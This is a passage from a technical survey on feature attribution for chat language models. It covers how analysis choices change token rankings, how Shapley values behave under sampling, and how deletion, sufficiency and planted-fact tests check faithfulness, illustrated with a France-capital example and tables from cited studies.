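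This mistake can lead a developer to fix the wrong thing. Suppose a model adds a false statement to a summary, and the attribution method gives most of the credit to the summary's preceding words. The developer may conclude that the source document is harmless and adjust how the model generates text, even if a misleading sentence in the document caused the error.

Scoring only the prompt avoids this fallacy, but the scores still depend on which part of the reply the analyst explains. If the reply is "The capital of France is Paris", deleting "France" from the prompt may barely change the probability of "Paris", because "France" already appears earlier in the reply. The drop occurs at that earlier point, when the model has to produce the word "France". An analyst would therefore find that the country in the question mattered when explaining the whole reply, but hardly mattered when explaining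 only the token "Paris".

Nguyen argues that an attribution claim has no definite meaning unless it specifies five things. The table applies them to the France prompt.

| What the claim must specify | Example for the France prompt |
|---|---|
| the scored quantity | log-probability |
| what is held fixed | the chat template and the original reply |
| the output to be explained | the whole reply, "Paris." |
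| how the model generates text | one token at a time, from left to right |
| what can receive credit | the five words of the user's message |

#### How much the ranking changes

Nguyen then changed one choice at a time and compared the rankings of the prompt tokens.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| logit or log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| logit or probability | 0.62 | 54% |
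| log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 43% |
| own reply scored or held fixed | 0.63 | 56% |

The last row is directly relevant to formatting tokens. When the reply tokens can receive credit, comparing only the prompt tokens means filtering out the reply afterwards, which gives quite different results from holding the reply fixed. The example of the cousin named Paris showed such a difference with invented numbers. Nguyen measured it in a real model, though for reply tokens and with a gradient method.

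The first three rows seem to conflict with Mohammadi's finding that the scored quantity hardly affects the ranking. One likely reason is the path that integrated gradients follow. At any single point, the gradient of a probability $P$ is

$$\nabla P = P \, \nabla \log P,$$

so probability and log-probability would rank the tokens' gradients in the same order. Along a path, however, this factor gives little weight to the points where the answer is still improbable. Log-probability counts those points fully. The logit can differ even at a single point because it ignores how well the other tokens in the vocabulary score.

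For leave-one-out, much of this problem disappears. If $P(N)$ is the reply's probability under the complete prompt and $P(N \setminus \{i\})$ is its probability without part $i$, then for any increasing function $g$ the score is

$$\phi_i = g\bigl(P(N)\bigr) - g\bigl(P(N \setminus \{i\})\bigr).$$

The first term is the same for every part, so the part whose removal leaves the lowest probability always ranks first. Choosing probability, log-probability or the log-odds of the reply therefore changes the size of the scores but not their order. The order can change with the Shapley value, which averages over many prompts, or with quantities that depend on more than the reply's probability, such as a logit.

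### When the reply is random

All the scores so far were calculated from exact probabilities. An analyst without access to them must sample replies, so the resulting scores also depend on chance.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows how sampling a new reply for each evaluation breaks one of the Shapley value's main guarantees, that the scores add up to the difference between the results for the complete and the empty prompt. For a prompt with two parts, a and b, the calculation uses the result for a alone twice. Half of it is added to the score for a, and half is subtracted from the score for b. With exact probabilities, these two terms cancel when the scores are summed. If the analyst samples a new reply each time and gets 0.8 first and 0.6 later, they leave an error of 0.1 in the sum.

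Saving and reusing the reply for each prompt restores the guarantee that the scores add up exactly. It also requires fewer runs, since ten parts need 1,024 replies instead of 10,240. But as Naudot and colleagues point out, the explanation may then make the model look less random than it is. A single unusual reply would affect several scores, and readers couldn't tell this from the result. Averaging several replies for each prompt makes the scores more stable, but they still won't add up exactly unless the analyst also reuses the averages.

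Naudot and colleagues tested these options on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini with prompts that list a patient's symptoms and ask for the most likely disease. They measured how similar each answer was to the answer for the full list. The version with saved results stayed closest to the ordinary Shapley calculation as the number of symptoms changed, while leave-one-out varied more. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because randomness in the model's replies also affected the Shapley calculation they used as the standard.

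Sampling can easily hide effects of the size that Mohammadi found. The four invisible characters changed a probability by 0.093. With 100 sampled replies per prompt, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.07, so the effect would be hard to tell from chance. With 1,000 replies per prompt, it would fall to about 0.02. Sampling 1,000 replies per prompt is practical for comparing two prompts, but not for a Shapley calculation that uses 50,000 prompts.

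Restricting a commercial model to a fixed set of answers may not solve the problem either. Mohammadi notes that if the analyst requires a structured answer, the service adds tokens describing that structure to the model's input. The analyst would then be scoring the user's words in a different prompt.

### Which choices to declare

On this evidence, the choices of players and method matter most. Grouping the words differently raised the share of the prices and times in Qwen from 19.1% to 64.7%. Switching from the Shapley value to leave-one-out more than doubled that share for Muse Glimmer on one question. The placeholder mainly affects the ranking of individual words. Changing the scored quantity made little difference to Mohammadi's Shapley values but a large difference to Nguyen's integrated gradients, so this choice may not be harmless.

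This order of importance is tentative. Mohammadi's tests of the setup cover one model and one type of question, and Nguyen's cover one small model. Neither study used a single perturbation method to compare scoring the chat template, filtering it out afterwards and holding it fixed. There is therefore still no direct measurement of how much this choice, which is central to the dispute over formatting tokens, affects the scores.

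Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reach a similar conclusion from a survey of 105 works. They argue that every local additive method depends on assumptions and that studies should report them. They also cite research in which six methods often ranked the same features very differently, with a median rank correlation below 0.5. Their list of choices includes the reference used to represent an absent feature, which Nguyen's five elements don't name separately. Two analysts could agree on all five elements and still get different word rankings if one replaced words with underscores and the other deleted them.

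For perturbation scores in a chat model, a usable declaration has to cover at least the following:

1. The model and the exact formatted prompt, including any default system message. If a commercial service hides the formatted prompt, the analyst should say so.
2. The players and their boundaries, and whether the remaining tokens were held fixed or filtered afterwards.
3. What replaced a missing part, including what happened to the spaces around it.
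4. The scored quantity and the reply it refers to. For sampled replies, this includes the temperature, the number of replies per prompt and whether the analyst reused saved results.
5. The method, the number of runs and the uncertainty that comes from sampling.

Two sentences would be enough for the France example: "We deleted each of the five words in the user's message in turn, along with one adjacent space, and kept Llama 3.1's chat template fixed, with no system message. Each score is the resulting drop in the log-probability of the original reply, 'Paris.', measured with one run per prompt."

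Mohammadi recommends writing down these choices before the model answers any prompt, because an analyst who sees the results first may keep the setup that gives the answer they hoped for. If a conclusion depends on how particular words rank, it's also worth repeating the calculation with a second placeholder and reporting both rankings. This takes only five more runs with leave-one-out on the France prompt.

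## How to test whether the scores are faithful to the model

Reporting every analysis choice makes the scores repeatable, but they can still be wrong about the model. The usual faithfulness tests perturb the prompt again, removing several parts together, and check whether the highest-scoring parts have the largest effects.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes the parts of a prompt one at a time, highest score first, without putting any back. After each removal, the analyst measures the probability of the original reply. If the scores are right, this probability should fall early and leave a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the parts in the same order, so a large area is better.

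Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each compare the complete prompt with just one altered prompt. Let $R$ be the set of highest-scoring parts, $F$ the formatting tokens that the analyst holds fixed, and $p(S)$ the probability of the original reply when only the parts in $S$ are present. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(N) - p(N \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(N) - p(R \cup F).$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important parts should ruin the reply. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because those parts alone should be nearly enough to produce the reply.

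The table shows deletion tests of three rankings for the France prompt, with invented probabilities. The players are the five words and the end-of-turn token. The first ranking orders the words by leave-one-out score: "France", "capital", "Name", "of", "the". The other two reverse the order of the words.

| Parts removed | Words in order, marker last | Words reversed, marker last | Marker first, words reversed |
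|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.82 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.75 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Area under the curve | 0.071 | 0.421 | 0.067 |

The area is the sum of the column, with the first and last values counted half, divided by the six steps. Of the first two rankings, the sensible one has a much smaller area, as it should. If $R$ contains "France" and "capital" and the template stays fixed, comprehensiveness is 0.74 − 0.010 = 0.73. Sufficiency is 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24, because the reply still has a probability of 0.50 when only those two words are left.

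### How a wrong ranking can win

The third ranking has the smallest area, even though it puts the words in exactly the wrong order. Removing the end-of-turn token first breaks the prompt, and after that the order of the words hardly matters. The insertion test doesn't reveal the mistake either, because the third ranking scores better there too, 0.071 to 0.067. It is the exact reverse of the first ranking, so each one's insertion curve is the other's deletion curve read backwards.

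Holding the marker fixed solves this. With only the five words as players, the area is 0.08 for the sensible order and 0.50 for the reverse.

A deletion test can also favor a method that uses the same operation as the test. Leave-one-out gives the top rank to the part whose removal lowers the reply's probability most, so no other ranking can do better at the first step of a deletion test that uses the same placeholder. Leave-one-out has no such guarantee at later steps and can do badly there, for instance when two interchangeable phrases both score near zero.

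*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* acknowledges this advantage for Value Zeroing, a method that scores a token by zeroing part of its internal representation. According to the paper, Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound in deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability. That claim seems too strong, given the problem with interchangeable parts. The paper's own deletion test counts how often the predicted label changes, which may weaken the advantage. Value Zeroing still came first for Llama 3.1 8B, with an average area of 0.286 against 0.231 for random rankings (larger is better), and second to raw attention for Mistral 7B.

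### Formatting in recent deletion tests

*Tracing the Evidence* prevents a ranking from winning by breaking the template. Its test removes only image and question tokens, leaves the chat template alone and keeps the reply fixed. It divides the removable tokens into at most 20 groups by the size of their scores, so a complete curve takes no more than 21 runs. If $f_k$ is the average probability per reply token (a geometric mean) after removing $k$ of $K$ groups, the deletion curve is

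$$r_k = \min_{j \le k} \frac{f_j - f_K}{f_0 - f_K}.$$

The fraction rescales the curve to run from 1 for the complete prompt to 0 for the fully perturbed one. The minimum prevents the curve from rising, so the ranking is still credited for a removal that damages the prompt even if the next removal repairs it. This would be a serious flaw if markers could be removed, which is another reason to exclude them.

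The paper also reports a second measure, which adds a penalty when a group's share of the total score differs from its share of the effect. This measure can penalize correct scores. In the France example, with the template fixed, "France" has 64% of the words' total score, but removing it causes 97% of the fall in probability, a mismatch of 0.33. The mismatch would be only 0.04 if the test used log-probability, as the scores do.

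The test is also somewhat circular, because VTRACE, the paper's own method, divides credit between the image and the text by replacing them with padding tokens, and the test replaces text the same way. Dividing credit this way lowered the average deletion area from 0.200 to 0.187, but part of that small improvement may come from the shared placeholder.

#### End-of-sequence tokens as placeholders

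Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, replace whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. Their method, CAGE, measures how each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on earlier generated sentences, then passes the credit back to the prompt. In all 80 comparisons in their main tables, CAGE had a smaller deletion area than adding up only the prompt's direct effects.

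In many chat models, the end-of-sequence token also closes a turn. If an analyst replaces a sentence in the middle of a user's message with this token, the model may treat the turn as finished. The rest of the message then follows without a role header, a pattern that probably never appeared in the model's training data.

If the test replaces a sentence with end-of-turn markers, the damage would depend on how much of the message follows that sentence, because all of that text would then come after the end of a turn. The effect would be largest for the first sentence and absent for the last. A ranking that puts early sentences first could therefore do well on the test for reasons unrelated to their content. Replacing longer sentences may also do more damage if the test inserts one marker for each token replaced.

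Walker and Ewetz don't test for this, so it's unclear how much it affected their results. Their test uses the same placeholder for every ranking, so CAGE's advantage may well be real. An analyst could check by repeating the test with deletion instead of the placeholder, or by inserting the markers between sentences of the complete prompt and seeing whether the reply becomes less probable.

### Correcting for how much text remains

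Deletion tests use only the order of the scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation* builds on two softer tests that also use the size of the scores. With each score $s_i$ scaled between 0 and 1, the sufficiency test keeps each token's embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise replaces it with a vector of zeros. The comprehensiveness test keeps the embedding with probability $1 - s_i$.

The tests then compare the model's probabilities for the next token with those under the original prompt. They measure the difference by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

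$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_j \bigl(\sqrt{P_j} - \sqrt{P'_j}\bigr)^2}.$$

Let $\Delta_0$ be the distance when every embedding is zero, $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to survive, and $\Delta_{\text{drop}}$ the distance when they tend to disappear. The two measures are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{drop}}}{\Delta_0},$$

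for sufficiency and comprehensiveness respectively. Higher is better for both.

A method can inflate its sufficiency by giving every token a high score, because more of the prompt is then kept. On movie reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18 and Value Zeroing kept 8. Random scores ranked second of eight on sufficiency, at 0.132 compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients.

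The correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average chance of survival equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.53 and are in the same order. The test repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, draws 15 random perturbations for each, and reports the area under the resulting curve. The table gives the averages over five datasets for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients with attention.

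| Method | Corrected sufficiency | Corrected comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Attention | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Saliency | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| Input times gradient | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |

All methods beat random scores on sufficiency, but three did worse than random on comprehensiveness, and Value Zeroing only matched random. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. In these smaller models, the advantage over random scores appeared only when more than half of the tokens were kept on average. The paper does not settle whether the model needs more context or the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

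The correction equalizes how much of the prompt is kept, but not which tokens are kept. If a method gives high scores to chat markers, the comprehensiveness test would still remove those markers more often, and the method could score better because the prompt is broken. The assistant header that the paper adds for Llama helps only if the perturbation leaves it in place. For a chat prompt, it would be safer to apply the correction only to content tokens.

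A variant of the test reuses the attention weights from the original prompt, so zeroing a token can't change them. This should reduce the disturbance from a missing attention sink, but it also hides any real influence a token has on where the model attends.

### Planting a cause

All of these tests compare the scores with the model's reaction to a damaged prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, avoid this by creating prompts where they know what caused the answer. In a long, irrelevant text, they hide a sentence saying that the password for Hagazin, an invented place, is "Yin", and they ask for the password at the end. The model can't know the answer from training, so it must come from that sentence. Before computing any scores, they check that the model answers correctly.

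An analyst can also change "Yin" to "Vin" in the planted sentence and check that the answer changes too, which confirms that the sentence caused the answer without damaging the prompt. Deletion tests have no equivalent check, because nobody knows in advance which words of an ordinary prompt the model used.

Zhang and colleagues measure the share of the total score that goes to the relevant parts:

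$$h = \frac{\text{score of system prompt, planted sentence and question}}{\text{score of all tokens}}.$$

One study tested seven methods based on gradients, attention, token removal and other signals. With Llama 2 7B and 1,000-token inputs, the best method, AT2, gave the relevant parts of the input 21.2% of the total score. TokenSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, gave them 17.7%. At 4,000 tokens, these shares fell to 6.6% and 5.2%, and one gradient method did slightly worse than giving every token the same score. Much of the misplaced score went to punctuation and common words such as "the".

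These results look like a collapse in long prompts, but the share falls partly because there are more irrelevant tokens to divide the score among. If the relevant parts make up a share $q$ of the tokens, the average relevant token scores

$$\frac{h / q}{(1 - h) / (1 - q)}$$

times as much as the average irrelevant one. The table applies this formula to the results for Mistral 7B. ABO is the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, which learns how much extra attention to each token makes the answer more probable.

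| Prompt length | Relevant share of tokens | AT2: share of score | AT2: relevant to irrelevant | ABO: share of score | ABO: relevant to irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.20% | 20.4% | 3.3 | 45.3% | 10.7 |
| 3,000 | 2.40% | 14.4% | 6.8 | 27.8% | 15.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.44% | 10.0% | 7.6 | 18.9% | 16.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.72% | 5.6% | 8.2 | 15.4% | 25.2 |

On this measure, both methods separate relevant from irrelevant tokens better as the prompt gets longer. Adding up scores over a long passage will still be badly misleading, because at 10,000 tokens more than 90% of AT2's total score is on irrelevant tokens. It may work much better to look only at the highest-scoring tokens.

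A separate experiment supports this. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and had Qwen3-14B answer questions about what was left. After removing 95% of the tokens, accuracy was 51.2% with ABO's scores, 36.2% with AT2's and 0% with equal scores. AT2 was the best of the older methods in both experiments, which makes it less likely that the planted password favors one kind of method by accident.

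The planted test counts the system prompt and the question as correct, so a method that gave all its credit to the question would score 100% without finding the password. It also tests only retrieval, so a method that finds the password may still fail on a problem that takes several steps.

In a chat prompt, the analyst also has to decide how to count the template. Suppose the planted sentence gets 20% of the score, the question 20%, the template 40% and the irrelevant text 20%. The relevant share is 40% if the template counts as irrelevant, 80% if it counts as relevant, and 67% if the analyst leaves it out. Reporting the share for each of the four parts avoids having to choose.

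#### When the two kinds of test disagree

Walker and Ewetz ran both kinds of test on the same methods, which is rare and makes it possible to compare the two tests. They inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of math problems, so only the original sentences should receive credit. Coverage is the fraction of original sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the score. The table compares integrated gradients with a perturbation method, both without CAGE. The integrated gradients path starts from the embedding of the end-of-sequence token. The perturbation method replaces each whole sentence with end-of-sequence tokens, as the deletion test does.

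| Model | Coverage: integrated gradients | Coverage: perturbation | Deletion area: integrated gradients | Deletion area: perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.551 | 0.237 | 0.257 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.262 | 0.429 | 0.285 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.382 | 0.191 | 0.310 | 0.238 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.230 | 0.204 | 0.195 |

Higher coverage and a smaller deletion area are better. In both Qwen models, integrated gradients found the right sentences more often but scored worse on the deletion test than the method that replaces whole sentences, which is also what the test does. Circularity would produce this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak because the two tests agreed for both Llama models, results varied widely between problems, and coverage penalizes a method for correctly giving one sentence most of the credit.

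### The objection that such tests don't work for language models

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that perturbation-based tests of faithfulness are unreliable for large language models. They discuss the explanations that models write for their own answers, but most of their argument also applies to attribution scores.

One reason they give is that a model may ignore the prompt and answer from memory. It may still predict a review's sentiment when no words expressing sentiment remain. The model may also react to the unnatural text, for example by refusing to answer. Small changes such as a missing comma can alter the output, and the same prompt can produce different replies on different runs. They don't consider replacing words with fluent text a safe alternative, because a model may exploit hidden patterns in synthetic text.

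Herrewijnen and colleagues partly answer the point about memory themselves. If an explanation identifies certain words as the cause of an answer, and the answer stays the same without them, this can count as evidence against the explanation. That is fair if the explanation is that the words were necessary, but less convincing if it is only that the model used them, since the model may answer from memory once they are gone. For example, a model asked to complete "To be, or not to be, that is the" will probably produce "question" whichever single word an analyst deletes. Planted facts avoid this problem because the model has no memory of Hagazin.

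Variation between runs matters less for scores based on the log-probability of a fixed reply, since they don't require sampling a new one. A tendency to refuse can still distort these scores by lowering the probability of the original reply. The averaging that Shilpika and colleagues use partly solves the problem of unnatural text. It works for single tokens, but a deletion test removes many tokens at once, and the number of possible combinations soon becomes too large to handle.

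Sensitivity to small changes is the hardest point to answer, because it's a property of the model and affects every test that alters the prompt. An analyst can at least measure it by making harmless edits, such as adding a space. If these change the reply's probability as much as removing the top-ranked word does, the deletion curve for that prompt is weak evidence of whether the scores are faithful. Overall, the objection is a good reason not to rely on a single deletion test, but it doesn't make all perturbation-based tests worthless.

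### Checks for a chat model

The following checks cover the main ways a chat model's scores can go wrong. Published work supports the first two and partly supports the fourth. The third and fifth are proposals.

1. *Random rankings (published).* Compare the deletion area with the areas for random orders of the same parts. *Faithfulness Evaluation* shows why this matters, since several established methods did no better than random on one of its measures. For the five words of the France prompt, 32 runs cover every possible subset and therefore all 120 orders. A longer prompt in 20 groups takes about 1,900 runs for 100 random orders. If more than a handful of those do as well as the real ranking, the scores say little about the order of importance.
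2. *A second placeholder (published).* Run the test with a different placeholder from the one that produced the scores. This removes the most direct form of circularity. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that the choice of replacement can change which attribution method appears most faithful. Avoid end-of-sequence tokens and other markers that the template uses.
3. *An equivalent template (proposal).* Score the same message in another format that the model was trained on, or with a harmless change to an optional part of the template, such as the date. First check that the reply's probability stays about the same. If it does but the words change places, their order depends on the formatting and not only on the message.
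4. *A planted cause (published for plain retrieval, a proposal for chat roles).* Hide an invented fact in a long message and ask for it, as Zhang and colleagues did. Then move the fact to the system message or an earlier turn. Each time, change the fact to confirm that the answer follows it, and report separate shares for the fact, the question, the template and everything else. A method that finds the fact in the user's message but not in the system message shouldn't be used to decide which of the two caused a reply.
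5. *Formatting fixed and free (proposal).* Compute the scores once with the template held fixed and once with its tokens as players, then compare the order of the words. Run the deletion test for both on the words alone, with the template intact, so that neither ranking can win by breaking the prompt. A short prompt such as the France one is a practical place to start, because the exact Shapley calculation with all fifteen tokens as players already includes every run needed with the template fixed.
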